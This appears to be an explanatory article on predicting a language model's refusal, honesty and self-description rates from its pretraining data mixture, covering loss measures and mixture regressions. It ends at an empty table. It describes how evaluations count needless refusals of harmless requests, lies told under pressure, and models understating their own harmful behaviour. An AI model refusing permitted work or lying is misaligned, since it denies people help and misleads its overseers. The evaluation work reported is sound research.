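# Predicting a language model's behaviour from its pretraining data mixture

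## Data mixtures, loss and behaviour: the question and its terms

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. It learns mostly from a pretraining corpus, often trillions of tokens long, which developers assemble from web pages, academic papers, computer code and other sources. Developers choose how much of each source to include, and these proportions affect what the model is good at. Researchers can use small-scale experiments to predict fairly well how accurately the finished model will predict text it has not seen. Much less research has examined whether the proportions also predict how the model will behave, such as how often it will refuse a request or contradict itself.

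### From documents to an assistant

The training corpus of Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a good example because its developers published the full recipe. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) lists a mix of 5.93 trillion tokens: 76.1% from web pages, 13.6% from academic PDFs, 6.89% from code on GitHub, 2.56% from mathematical web pages, 0.86% from papers in LaTeX, and 0.04% from Wikipedia and Wikibooks. The developers sampled some sources more heavily than others. Their pool held 137 billion tokens of code and the mix contains 409 billion, so the average code token appears about three times. The pool held 8.14 trillion tokens of web text, and the mix contains 4.51 trillion.

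Each of these sources is a domain, meaning a group of training documents that the developer chooses to treat as a unit. *Olmix* (Chen, Murray and colleagues, 2026), a framework for choosing the Olmo 3 mix, lets a domain be anything from a whole source to a single topic within it, and the Olmo 3 team sorted its web pages into 24 topics. A domain's mixture weight is the fraction of training tokens drawn from that domain. With *m* domains, the weights form a vector *w* = (*w*₁, …, *w*ₘ) whose entries are non-negative and sum to one, and a training run of *R* tokens takes *wᵢR* of them from domain *i*. Because the sum is fixed, raising one weight means lowering at least one other, so the effect of adding code always depends on what the code replaces.

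Serious candidates for the same model can differ a good deal. Before training their 2026 models, the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence compared three mixtures, whose weights *K2-Horizon* (2026) gives in full:

| Domain (% of training tokens) | Web-heavy | Math-heavy | Instruction-heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | 36.8 | 24.5 | 23.0 |
| Source code | 13.4 | 11.5 | 10.0 |
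| Synthetic code reasoning | 11.6 | 14.0 | 9.9 |
| Mathematical reasoning | 12.7 | 23.9 | 20.0 |
| Instructions with model answers | 4.1 | 8.6 | 13.1 |
| Synthetic texts showing planning, reasoning and the like | 16.4 | 12.5 | 19.0 |
| Languages other than English | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

Pretraining on such a mixture produces a base model, which only continues text. Given a question, a base model may answer it or continue with five more questions, as in an exam paper. Two further stages turn it into an assistant.

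The first is midtraining, a late stage of training on documents. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) says the word has no standard definition, and uses it for any phase between pretraining and post-training, typically on more specialised data (code, mathematics, instructions) with general text still mixed in. Its size varies widely. Olmo 3 used 100 billion tokens for midtraining and the K2-Horizon flagship used about 1.9 trillion, so one laboratory could easily count as pretraining data what another counts as midtraining data.

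Post-training comes next, and in Olmo 3 it has three steps. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on demonstrations of good replies. Preference training uses pairs of replies, one better than the other. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, and training favours those that earn a high score. Most people only use post-trained models, so several stages of training separate the behaviour they see from the pretraining mixture.

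### Loss, perplexity and bits per byte

The usual yardstick for a mixture is validation loss: the average negative log-probability that the model gives to the tokens of held-out text, that is, text kept out of training. One such set, which *Byte Language Models* (2026) borrows from the training of Olmo 3, holds 18,523 documents from web crawls, books, Reddit, code, Wikipedia and several other places. For a text of *N* tokens *t*₁, …, *t*_N the loss is

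L = −(1/N) · Σₙ ln p(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁).

Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, e^L. Bits per byte (BPB) is the total negative log-probability of a text in bits, divided by the text's length in bytes. For a text of N tokens and B bytes, BPB = (N/B) · L / ln 2.

Suppose the held-out text is "The cat sat down", which is 16 bytes long, and the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) splits it into four tokens. The model gives these tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, which correspond to 1, 2, 3 and 2 bits, or 8 bits in total. The loss is the average per token, which is 2 bits, or 1.39 in natural logarithms. The perplexity is e^1.39 = 4, which is the uncertainty of a choice among four equally likely tokens. The bits per byte (BPB) is 8/16 = 0.5. Suppose a second model's tokenizer splits the same sentence into eight tokens, and the total is again 8 bits. Its loss is only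 0.69 and its perplexity 2, although it predicted the sentence no better. Its BPB is still 0.5, which is why people prefer BPB for comparing models with different tokenizers.

BPB still depends partly on the tokenizer. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, looked at untrained models that spread their probability evenly over the vocabulary. On English web text, the BPB of these models is lowest at a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens. The paper also examined one network trained on the same documents with 85 different tokenizers. BPB on a benchmark's own text correlated only weakly with the benchmark score, between +0.02 and −0.30 on four benchmarks. Both results come from varying the tokenizer, which researchers can hold fixed when they compare mixtures.

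Developers also measure BPB on the correct answers to test questions. In *Olmix*, Chen and colleagues average it over 52 tasks in mathematics, code and common-sense question answering. Ettinger and colleagues explain that small models often score no better than chance on such tests, but the probability they give to the right answer already shows useful differences. However, this measures how well a model predicts words that somebody else chose, rather than its behaviour, which concerns the words it produces.

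### Propensities, and how to count them

Evaluators distinguish a model's capabilities, what it can do, from its propensities, what it tends to do (*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, 2026). For example, a model may be able to explain how a lock works but decline nine times out of ten. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) adds that more of a capability helps, or at least does no harm, whereas a propensity can be too strong or too weak. Its example is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The expected values are $10, $15 and $5, so a very cautious model and a reckless one both choose badly.

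They also object, with reason, that a single propensity score depends on which situations the test contains, and that it can confuse tendency with ability. Separating tendency from ability requires careful test design. The first problem is partly solved by defining a propensity as how often a model shows a given behaviour *over a stated set of prompts*, since a 30% refusal rate, for example, is hard to interpret without knowing what people asked the model.

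Three propensities matter here. The first is refusal, which takes two rates to measure: the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, which developers generally want high, and the share of harmless requests that it refuses, which they want low. A model that refuses everything gets the best possible score on the first rate and the worst possible score on the second. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) separately counts harmful prompts complied with and benign prompts refused. Ambiguous replies, such as a request for missing information, stay in the total but count as neither compliance nor refusal, so 40% compliance does not imply 60% refusal.

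Methods for detecting refusals differ in accuracy. The simplest, string matching, searches a reply for stock phrases such as "I cannot". *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) tested a list of 31 phrases against human labels on 200 replies from 32 models and found that it missed 41 of 94 refusals, mostly because the models had declined in less direct language. A fine-tuned judge model agreed with the human consensus about as well as the two annotators agreed with each other (a kappa, or agreement corrected for chance, of 0.80 against 0.81). *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found a smaller gap between methods on replies to XSTest, a set of prompts for catching needless refusals. String matching agreed with human labels on 90.0% of replies, and WildGuard, a classifier trained to detect refusals, on 96.3%.

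A general-purpose model can also judge replies by following written instructions. The judge in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) labels a reply as a refusal if it gives no substantive help or offers a safe alternative. Its labels closely matched those of a second judge (kappa 0.88), but its agreement with a native speaker in Telugu was only 0.56. Stricter or looser instructions would presumably produce different refusal rates for the same replies.

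The choice of scorer matters most when the models being compared phrase their responses differently. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) scored Gemma models on XSTest with both string matching and a classifier, LlamaGuard-3. On the base model, string matching gave a lower refusal rate than the classifier (0.4% against 3.2%), because base models do not reliably produce the stock phrases it matches. On fine-tuned models, the classifier usually gave the lower rate. The difference between the two scorers can therefore change sign from one stage of training to the next, and it could also change sign from one mixture to another. For example, a mixture rich in chat transcripts might teach a model to say "I'm sorry" without making it refuse more often, and string matching would then wrongly show a change in its propensity to refuse.

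Honesty, the second outcome, means saying what the model itself represents as true. Accuracy is whether that representation is correct. A model that has the date of a treaty wrong and repeats the wrong date is honest but inaccurate. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) separates the two by comparing a model's replies to two kinds of prompt. A pressure prompt gives the model a reason to misstate a fact, for instance in a press statement for a company. Neutral prompts then ask about the same fact several times, and a consistent answer counts as the model's belief. A judge model extracts the claim from each reply, a program compares the claims, and a mismatch counts as a lie. On 150 examples, this procedure agreed with manual labels 86.4% of the time.

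Across 27 models available in early 2025, accuracy rose with training compute (a rank correlation of 0.87) and honesty fell (−0.60), so a prediction of one would have been a poor guide to the other. However, the honesty score is one minus the rate of lying, and evasive replies do not count as lies, so a model that evaded every awkward question would receive a perfect honesty score.

Self-description, the third, covers what a model says it is and how it says it would act. Researchers ask for it directly, or use questionnaires and multiple-choice personality tests. In two studies, the answers were a poor substitute for measuring behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked 12 models to forecast their own rates of behaviour in nine evaluations. When the models saw only a description of the situation, their forecasts correlated with the measured rates at +0.04 and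 understated harmful behaviour by 19 percentage points on average. The average behaviour of other models correlated with the measured rates at +0.53. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), self-ratings and human ratings for nine profiled models were unrelated or inversely related on every trait except verbosity. Self-description is worth predicting for its own sake, but a model whose data mixture leads it to describe itself as careful may still act carelessly.

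All three outcomes are hard to measure in base models, because these models do not reliably reply as an assistant would. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) use multiple-choice questions to address this. They tell the base model that it is an AI assistant, describe a scenario, and offer an aligned action and a misaligned one. Each of their 4,174 questions appears in eight formats (four wordings, each with the options in both orders), so that a bias towards option A is not mistaken for a propensity. They call the resulting tendencies the model's alignment prior. This method allows measurement before post-training, but it is somewhat less realistic, because picking an option is not the same as writing a reply or taking an action.

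### What a prediction has to get right

The question can now take a precise form. Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining*, treat the trained model as a function of its weights, θ(*w*), and look for the *w* that minimises the validation loss L(θ(*w*)). For behaviour, replace the loss with a rate *r*, and insert post-training, *P*, where the outcome concerns a finished assistant:

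w → θ(w) → P(θ(w)) → r.

RegMix and data mixing laws fit the map from *w* to loss using many small training runs. No known study has fitted a map from *w* to refusal, honesty or self-description across many pretraining mixtures, and the evidence on whether this would work is mostly indirect.

A developer would want the answer before the main training run because that run accounts for most of the cost. Ettinger and colleagues report that the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 took about 56 days on 1,024 H100 processors, at a cost of about $2.75 million, and that 47 of those days came before post-training. If the developer discovers a bad tendency after the main run, they can either try to train it away or pay for another run.

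How accurate a prediction must be depends on its use. At a minimum, it should give the direction of an effect, meaning whether more of one domain, at the expense of another, raises or lowers the rate of a behaviour. Choosing among candidate mixtures requires a ranking. Deciding whether a model will meet a fixed standard requires the rate itself, which a good ranking does not supply. If models trained on three mixtures refuse 2%, 4% and 6% of harmless requests, and a method predicts 20%, 40% and 60%, it ranks the mixtures correctly. But a developer whose limit is 5% would reject all three, including the two that meet it.

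Different statistics test these demands. In *Olmix*, Chen and colleagues use rank correlation to test whether small models rank mixtures in the same order as a one-billion-parameter model. The correlation exceeded 0.89 for models with at least 15 million parameters, but fell to 0.73 for models with one million. Rank correlation does not measure the size of the errors, so Blandfort and Pawar also report absolute error and signed bias.

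A ranking of data mixtures may hold only at the model size where it was measured, even if the measurement is free of error. When the K2 Team trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on its three mixtures, the instruction-heavy one had the best average over 13 benchmarks (40.5) and the web-heavy one the worst (36.6). Scaling laws fitted to small runs predicted that the web-heavy mixture would do better than the instruction-heavy one at 31 billion parameters, 57.4 against 55.1. The team followed the prediction and derived all the production mixtures in *K2-Horizon* from the web-heavy candidate, so the predicted reversal has not been tested directly at full size.

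## How regressions from mixture to loss work

Training a large model on every candidate mixture would take too much compute, so developers estimate the loss of an untried mixture from many small runs. *Olmix* (Chen et al.) describes three steps that many of these methods share. First, the developer trains a swarm, a set of small proxy models that differ only in their mixture weights. Second, the developer fits a regression that predicts the measured loss from the mixture weights. Third, the developer searches for the mixture weights with the lowest predicted loss and trains the large model on that mixture.

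### A fit worked by hand

The simplest case has two domains. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Laws*, trained models of 70 million and 160 million parameters on GitHub code and Pile-CC, the web text in a public corpus called the Pile. Code made up 25%, 37.5%, 50%, 62.5% or 75% of the tokens. For each domain, they subtracted a constant from the validation loss and took the logarithm, and the results lay on a straight line when plotted against that domain's weight. In other words, the loss follows an exponential curve:

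L(w) = c + k · exp(t · w).

Here *c* is the loss that no change of mixture can remove, *k* sets the size of the removable part, and *t* sets how fast that part changes as the weight *w* grows. A negative *t* means that giving the domain more weight lowers the loss.

With invented numbers and no noise, three runs are enough to find the three unknowns. Suppose the loss on held-out code is 1.80, 1.40 and 1.20 at code weights of 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75. It falls by 0.40 and then by 0.20, so each extra quarter of code halves the removable part. A quantity that has just halved by losing 0.20 has 0.20 left, which gives c = 1.20 − 0.20 = 1.00. The removable parts are then 0.80, 0.40 and 0.20. Since exp(0.25t) = 1/2, t is −2.77, and going back one more step, to zero code, gives k = 1.60. The fitted curve is

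L_code(w) = 1.00 + 1.60 · exp(−2.77w).

For a held-out mixture with 62.5% code, the curve gives a loss of 1.28. To test this, the developer trains a fourth model on that mixture. If its loss is 1.29, the relative error is about half a percent.

Suppose the same three runs had losses of 2.90, 3.00 and 3.20 on web text. Fitting these losses the same way gives L_web(w) = 2.80 + 0.80 · exp(−2.77(1 − w)), where 1 − w is the web weight. A developer who cares equally about both domains would minimise the average of the two curves. The average losses of the three trained mixtures are 2.35, 2.20 and 2.20. The fitted average is lowest at 62.5% code, where it is 2.18, so the regression predicts that this mixture would have a lower average loss than any in the swarm.

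Real losses contain noise, and its effect depends on where the prediction lies. If the middle code loss had been 1.41 instead of 1.40, the estimate of *c* would fall from 1.00 to about 0.96. The prediction at 62.5% code would move by only 0.006, but the prediction for a mixture with no code would move by almost 0.08. Fits are therefore much more reliable between the trained mixtures than beyond them. Ye and colleagues similarly note that weights must lie between 0 and 1, so with a well-spread swarm, most predictions fall between trained mixtures, where many different formulas would work well.

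### Formulas for many domains

With more than two domains, the loss on domain *i* can depend on every weight in the mixture. Ye and colleagues tried four formulas on mixtures of code, books and web text and settled on

Lᵢ(w) = cᵢ + kᵢ · exp(Σⱼ tᵢⱼwⱼ),

where tᵢⱼ measures how training on domain *j* affects the loss on domain *i*. They fitted it to 24 mixtures and predicted eight others. The mean absolute error was 0.037 on code, 0.007 on books and 0.008 on web text. Guessing the midpoint of the observed losses every time would have given errors of 0.88, 0.13 and 0.10. In a separate fit to five broad domains, most of the cross-effects were close to zero. There were exceptions in both directions: dialogue helped with internet text, while code and mathematics made prose harder to predict.

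Ge, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *BiMix*, use a power law instead, and include the number of training steps, *s*:

Lᵢ(wᵢ, s) = (Aᵢ / wᵢ^αᵢ) · (Bᵢ / s^βᵢ + Cᵢ).

Doubling a domain's weight always multiplies its predicted loss by the same factor, 2^(−αᵢ), so the loss is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. The formula uses only the domain's own weight, which keeps it to five coefficients per domain. As a result, it predicts the same code loss for a mixture with 10% code whether the other 90% is mathematics or poetry. The predicted loss also goes to infinity as the weight approaches zero. Ye and colleagues rejected power laws for this reason, since a model that has seen no text from a domain can still predict it tolerably from what it learned elsewhere.

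BiMix's reported accuracy is less impressive than it sounds. Its mean relative error is below 0.2%, but this was measured by predicting the last checkpoint of each run from earlier ones, the nearest of which was only about 5% of the run away. In a harder test, BiMix predicted the losses of two mixtures that weren't used in the fit, and the share of variance explained (R²) averaged 0.97 on the Pile and 0.99 on SlimPajama, another public corpus. However, Ge and colleagues calculated R² across the checkpoints of a run, so a formula can score well largely by predicting that loss falls during training. This makes the score weaker evidence that the formula captures the effect of the mixture.

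### RegMix

*RegMix* (Liu, Zheng et al., 2024) uses two general-purpose regressions rather than a special formula. One is linear, L = ω₀ + Σᵢ ωᵢwᵢ, with a penalty on large coefficients. The other, LightGBM, adds up many small decision trees. Each tree splits the mixtures by simple conditions, such as whether the web weight exceeds 30%, and corrects the errors left by the trees before it. LightGBM can fit almost any shape, including interactions between domains, but it needs many more runs.

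RegMix trained 512 models of one million parameters, each on a billion tokens from a random mixture of 17 Pile domains. The mixtures ranged widely around the domains' natural proportions. It then fitted a linear regression and a LightGBM model to predict loss on Pile-CC from the mixture, and tested both on 64 models of one billion parameters, each trained on 25 billion tokens from a new mixture. The rank correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.97 for LightGBM and 0.88 for the linear regression. Training all 512 small models took about 2% of the computation needed for a single one-billion-parameter run.

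To pick a mixture, they scored simulated mixtures with the regression (a million take less than ten seconds) and averaged the best 100. The resulting model had a lower loss than any of the 64. It also averaged 47.3 on 14 benchmarks, against 45.1 for a model trained on the mixture that the Pile's creators had chosen by hand. But training on Pile-CC alone gave 46.8, so someone who guessed that web text was the best training data could have got most of the benchmark gain without the regression.

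Liu and colleagues also plotted each domain's loss against its own weight on logarithmic axes, using all their small runs. The points for a domain of mathematical exercises fell close to a straight line, perhaps because that domain resembles nothing else in the corpus, but the points for most domains, including Pile-CC, did not. *BiMix* reports straight lines, but it used only six mixtures per corpus, which could easily be too few to show the scatter that appears across hundreds of mixtures. Liu and colleagues take their plot as evidence that mixture effects go beyond scaling laws in general. It is good evidence against formulas that use only a domain's own weight, but it does not test the exponential law of Ye and colleagues, which uses all the weights.

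### How many proxy models, and how large

Each of these papers reports a good fit for its own regression. Chen and colleagues compared them on the same data, 24 topics of web text, and found that the winner depends on the size of the swarm. The BiMix formula did best with 25 runs and the exponential law with 75 or more, while LightGBM still lacked data at 118. They adopted a slightly shorter exponential law for Olmo 3:

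fᵢ(w) = cᵢ + exp(Σⱼ aᵢⱼwⱼ).

The factor *k* is gone because it was redundant. The weights sum to one, so adding the same number to every aᵢⱼ multiplies the exponential by a constant, as *k* did. With *m* domains this leaves m + 1 unknowns, and finding them takes at least m + 1 runs. Chen and colleagues recommend about 3(m + 1), after trying swarms of different sizes with 6, 12, 18 and 24 domains. This rule gives 75 runs for 24 domains. For RegMix's 17 domains it would give 54 runs rather than 512, although 54 would be too few to fit LightGBM.

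The outcome here is the BPB of correct answers on their test tasks, rather than ordinary validation loss. Chen and colleagues fit one curve per task and average the predictions. One-billion-parameter models trained on the resulting mixture reached a BPB of 0.765, against 0.774 when a single curve was fitted to the average. They then choose the weights that minimise

(1/n) · Σᵢ fᵢ(w) + λ · KL(w‖w₀),

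where *n* is the number of tasks and the second term is a penalty for moving away from the domains' natural proportions, *w*₀. A further constraint limits how often any domain repeats. Without the penalty, the search found mixtures with a better predicted BPB, but the models trained on them did worse. This is what one would expect when a search covers a huge number of mixtures, since the lowest prediction is often one that the regression has got wrong.

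Chen and colleagues checked RegMix's public code and found that its "1M" proxy models have closer to 15 million parameters. Liu and colleagues probably leave embeddings out of their count. The embedding table stores a list of numbers for every token in the vocabulary, and in a tiny model it can easily have more parameters than everything else combined. The difference matters because Chen and colleagues found rankings much less reliable at one million parameters than at 15 million or more. If the missing embeddings explain the gap, the two papers' findings on proxy size are consistent, and only their parameter counts differ.

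Researchers disagree on whether a ranking of mixtures found on small models holds for large ones. RegMix assumes that it does. Ye and colleagues trained 20 mixtures at several model sizes and found that at most ten of them kept the same order at every size. The rank correlation could still be high, because swaps between mixtures with nearly equal losses don't affect it much. But those swaps matter to a developer choosing between the top few mixtures. Ye and colleagues therefore first extrapolate each mixture's loss to the target model size and training length, then fit the mixing law to the extrapolated losses. For a one-billion-parameter model, the mixture they chose reached the default mixture's final loss in 73% of the training steps.

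Shukor, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, put everything into one formula, with *N* for parameters and *D* for training tokens:

L = E + 1 / (Σᵢ Cᵢwᵢ^γᵢ) + A / N^α + B / D^β.

This additive law gives the mixture its own term, so the best mixture is the same at every scale. The joint law instead lets *A* and *B* depend on the mixture weights, so the best mixture can change as models grow. They fitted both laws to language models of 412 million to 1.4 billion parameters and predicted the losses of models with 3 billion and 7 billion. The additive law was more accurate on GitHub code, with an error of 1.17% against 2.51% for the joint law. The joint law was more accurate on arXiv papers, with an error of 1.62% against 2.09%. The larger models covered only four mixtures at 3 billion parameters and one at 7 billion, which is too few to show whether the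 best mixture changes with scale.

### Why the losses behave this way

All of these formulas are empirical. Dai and Zheng (2026), in *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws*, offer a theory of where they come from. They picture each domain as a long list of skills, from very common to very rare. The common ones, such as basic grammar, are shared by all domains, while the rare ones each belong to a single domain. A model has room for a limited number of skills, and training fills that room with whichever skills reduce the training loss most. The loss on domain *i* is then approximately

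Lᵢ(w) = cᵢ · xᵢ(w)^(−bᵢ) + Aᵢ · (Dwᵢ)^(−aᵢ) + Eᵢ,

where xᵢ(w) is how far down domain *i*'s list the model gets, and Eᵢ is a loss that nothing removes.

The first term describes how domains compete for the model's capacity. If two domains are equally difficult, b = 1, and shared skills are ignored, capacity divides between them in proportion to the square roots of their weights. At 50% code, code gets half the capacity. At 20% code, it gets a third, because √0.2 is half of √0.8. The loss from unlearned code skills then rises by half. Since the domains share a fixed total capacity, changing the weight of any one of them can affect the loss on all the others.

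The second term describes noise reduction. Even when a model has room for a skill, it learns the skill imperfectly from few examples, and this error shrinks as the number of tokens from the domain, Dwᵢ, grows. The theory needs this term because capacity competition alone implies that the best training mixture is always identical to the mixture the developer wants the model to do well on, whereas in practice the two often differ. Once noise is included, the best training mixture gives extra weight to domains that are harder to learn.

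Dai and Zheng tested their formula on RegMix's 64 large models, fitting it to some and predicting the rest. Its mean relative error was 1.5%, against 2.2% for the additive law, 3.0% for BiMix, 6.5% for LightGBM and 7.0% for the exponential law. It needs 85 coefficients for the 17 domains, against 595 for the additive law. The comparison is somewhat unfair to LightGBM, which was trained on fewer than 64 runs. The ranking of the other methods also depends on the error measure, since the exponential law beats BiMix on mean absolute error (0.059 against 0.144). The result makes the theory more credible, but an accurate formula can still be derived from a wrong mechanism, and no one has counted a real model's skills.

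### How strongly loss responds to the mixture

Biggs, Soro and colleagues (2026), in *A Night at the LLM Zoo*, measured the size of the effect. They trained 100 small models at each of three sizes on mixtures of five domains. All models of a given size shared the first 85% of their training, and each model then trained on its own mixture for the last 15%. The table gives the slope of log perplexity, which is the loss, against the weight of the matching domain.

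| Domain | 51M parameters | 124M parameters | 355M parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | −0.63 | −0.75 | −0.82 |
| Code | −0.64 | −0.62 | −0.62 |
| Mathematics | −0.74 | −0.80 | −0.86 |
| Books | −0.36 | −0.43 | −0.47 |
| French | −1.06 | −0.92 | −0.90 |

At 355 million parameters, adding ten percentage points of web text to the mixture lowers the loss on web text by 0.082, which reduces perplexity by about 8%. The same increase in books, which probably overlap with the other domains, reduces perplexity on books by 4% to 5%. These effects are easy to distinguish from seed variance, since two models trained on the same mixture with different seeds differ by about 1% in perplexity. The slopes would probably differ if the mixtures had varied throughout training.

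A linear function of the mixture weights predicts perplexity only roughly, though. When Biggs and colleagues left out each mixture in turn and predicted its perplexities, the average error was 10–13% with a linear function, 7–8% with a quadratic function, and 12–14% when they ignored the mixture. Mixtures at the extremes were by far the hardest to predict. Copying the perplexities of the most similar trained mixture gave an error of about 4% for blends, but 27–32% for models trained on a single domain. As in the worked example, predictions beyond the range of the swarm are much less reliable than those inside it.

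### What makes loss predictable

These fits benefit from loss being continuous. A slightly different mixture gives slightly different probabilities, which change the loss even if the model's most likely answer stays the same. Biggs and colleagues gave 435 models 2,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. The models' accuracies took at most ten distinct values, all close to chance, but the probabilities they gave to the answers differed on every question. A regression on accuracy would have had almost no variation to fit. Loss can still bend sharply as the mixture changes, and a smooth formula would miss a threshold below which a domain has no effect.

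Loss is also an average over a very large number of tokens. If the loss on individual tokens has a standard deviation of 3, the average over a million independent tokens has a standard error of 0.003. Neighbouring tokens are not independent, so the true error is larger, but developers compare models on the same text, which cancels much of it. Most of the remaining error is seed variance, which is also small.

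Finally, loss is the quantity that training minimises. The training objective is the weighted sum Σᵢ wᵢLᵢ, so a domain's mixture weight sets how much its loss counts. With two domains and perfect training, increasing the weight on code can never raise the loss on code. If it did, the new model would need a low enough loss on web text to achieve a lower total than the old model, even with code counting for more. It would then also have a lower total under the old weights, where code counted for less, so perfect training would have produced it under those weights. Real training is imperfect, but close enough that the loss will probably move in the expected direction. The refusal rate is not a term in the sum, so a domain's weight can affect it only through what the domain's text teaches, and the objective does not determine whether the rate will rise or fall.

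## Comparisons across corpora: when equal loss does not mean equal behaviour

A developer who can predict a model's loss but not its behaviour could use loss as a proxy if models with equal loss behaved alike, whatever text they were trained on. Most research on this question concerns capabilities, for which loss is a good proxy as long as the training data stay the same.

### Models trained on the same data

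Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, compared losses on general text with losses on test questions, using more than 6,000 checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training). The test loss is the loss on the correct answer, given the question. For any one pretraining corpus, the two losses follow a shifted power law:

L_test ≈ K · (L_val − E_val)^κ + E_test.

Here E_val and E_test are the lowest losses that a model trained on this corpus can reach, and *K* and κ are fitted constants. A larger model, or one that trains for longer, moves along the same curve. Changing the tokenizer made little difference, and changing the optimizer settings, context length or architecture made almost none. The paper compares Llama, a transformer, with Mamba, which processes text very differently, after both had trained on an uncopyrighted version of the Pile. Both had an average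 validation loss of 3.41, and their average test losses were 4.68 and 4.70.

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, call this the perplexity–capability correspondence and use it to compare model designs with little compute. If two designs learn from the same data, the one that reaches a lower loss should also be more capable. They checked this on two versions of the transformer that place normalization layers differently, and accuracy on easy science questions followed the same trend against loss for both. This is fairly strong evidence about capabilities, but Mayilvahanan and colleagues leave open whether models on the same curve also behave similarly.

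Loss can also track accuracy when the mixture changes. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ShapleyLaw*, varied the shares of ten languages and predicted the loss on language *j* with

Lⱼ = (Eⱼ + Aⱼ/N^αⱼ + Bⱼ/D^βⱼ) · Θⱼ^(−γⱼ), where Θⱼ = Σᵢ wᵢφᵢⱼ.

The bracket depends only on the number of parameters, *N*, and training tokens, *D*. Θⱼ measures how much of the mixture is useful for language *j*. It multiplies each language's weight by φᵢⱼ, which rates how much language *i* helps with language *j* on a scale from 0 to 1. φᵢⱼ is estimated with the Shapley value from game theory, which averages how much a language lowers the loss when it is added to each possible set of other languages. Japanese, for example, helps with Chinese much more than Spanish does. With Chinese held at 5% of the mixture and Spanish traded for Japanese, the formula explained 93% of the variation in Chinese loss.

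They then compared loss with accuracy on three multiple-choice benchmarks, using models of 1.46 billion parameters. The mixtures ranged from a single language to an even split of all ten. For each benchmark and language, accuracy rose almost linearly with exp(−loss) on held-out text in that language. The ten fits explained 91% of the variation on average, and the lowest figure was 68%, for Japanese.

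This is the best evidence that loss can stand in for another outcome across mixtures, but the conditions were favourable. The mixtures changed how much Spanish a model read, and probably not what kind of Spanish. Each fit also related test scores to loss in the same language, and both mostly reflect how well the model knows that language. It is much less clear which held-out text to measure loss on when the outcome is refusal or honesty.

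### Models trained on different data

Mayilvahanan and colleagues also trained the same 417-million-parameter Llama on three corpora, for about 8 billion tokens each. FineWeb-Edu consists of web pages selected for educational value, and C4 is an older, more general web corpus.

| Training corpus | Average validation loss | Average test loss | MMLU (exam questions) | HellaSwag (common sense) | PIQA (everyday physics) |
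|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 3.58 | 4.04 | 2.24 | 3.02 | 3.96 |
| C4 | 3.58 | 4.78 | 5.33 | 2.95 | 3.76 |
| The Pile (uncopyrighted) | 3.41 | 4.68 | 4.46 | 3.26 | 4.18 |

The FineWeb-Edu and C4 models have the same average validation loss but very different test losses. Most of the gap comes from MMLU, where the FineWeb-Edu model is better, while the C4 model is slightly better at common sense and everyday physics.

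The Pile model has the lowest validation loss, yet it does worse than the FineWeb-Edu model on every test. Its loss is lowest partly because one of the five validation sets comes from the Pile. Without that set, the FineWeb-Edu model has the lower average loss, so whether two models have equal loss depends on which held-out text is used.

Lourie and colleagues accept that changing the data breaks the correspondence, and they recommend their method only for improving models on fixed data. This is a serious limitation here, because mixture regressions are meant to compare different data.

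Ge, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Capability Salience Vector*, trained two series of models on the same sources in different proportions. After equal amounts of computation, the two series scored differently on HellaSwag and on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, but equal computation does not guarantee equal loss. They also found open models with the same validation loss but different scores on MMLU and BBH, though those models differ in much more than their data. Neither comparison isolates the effect of data at equal loss as cleanly as the comparison between the FineWeb-Edu and C4 models.

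Their proposed solution is to stop counting every token equally. They replace the average loss with a weighted one,

C = −(1/N_c) · Σᵢ vᵢ · ln p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁),

where N_c is the number of characters in the text and vᵢ is the importance of token *i* for a given benchmark. An S-shaped curve then converts *C* into a predicted score. To find the importance weights, they add a small scoring layer to a frozen language model and train it until the curve reproduces the known scores of other models. With 550 example texts and more than 50 open models, the mean squared error was of the order of 0.001, or about three percentage points.

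The losses on individual tokens therefore contain information that the average discards, and this could be true for behaviour as well. But the method needs existing measurements of behaviour from dozens of models. The researchers also included early checkpoints from their own two series in the fit used to predict those series' scores, so they did not test the method on entirely unseen mixtures.

Loss can also be misleading about which domains are worth adding. In *Conditional Transfer from Controlled Pretraining Mixtures to Code* (Rubin, 2026), 70% of every mixture was the same Python code. The other 30% varied between OpenCodeInstruct (programming instructions with answers), 12 synthetic tasks such as predicting a short program's output, and 15 standard probes such as reversing a string. Every model then received the same fine-tuning on OpenCodeInstruct. The outcome was the share of HumanEval's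 164 programming problems that a model solved at least once in 20 attempts.

Rubin separates three properties that are easy to confuse when loss falls. A task is diagnostic if its loss tracks the general progress of training. It is teachable if its loss falls more when the model sees more of the task. A source transfers if a larger share of it improves the outcome the developer cares about. Ten of the 12 synthetic tasks were detectably teachable, compared with four of the 15 probes, so a developer who looked only at loss would probably want plenty of the synthetic tasks. The table shows the results of replacing OpenCodeInstruct with the synthetic tasks in the variable part of the mixture.

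| Synthetic tasks (% of the variable part) | 0 | 25 | 50 | 75 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
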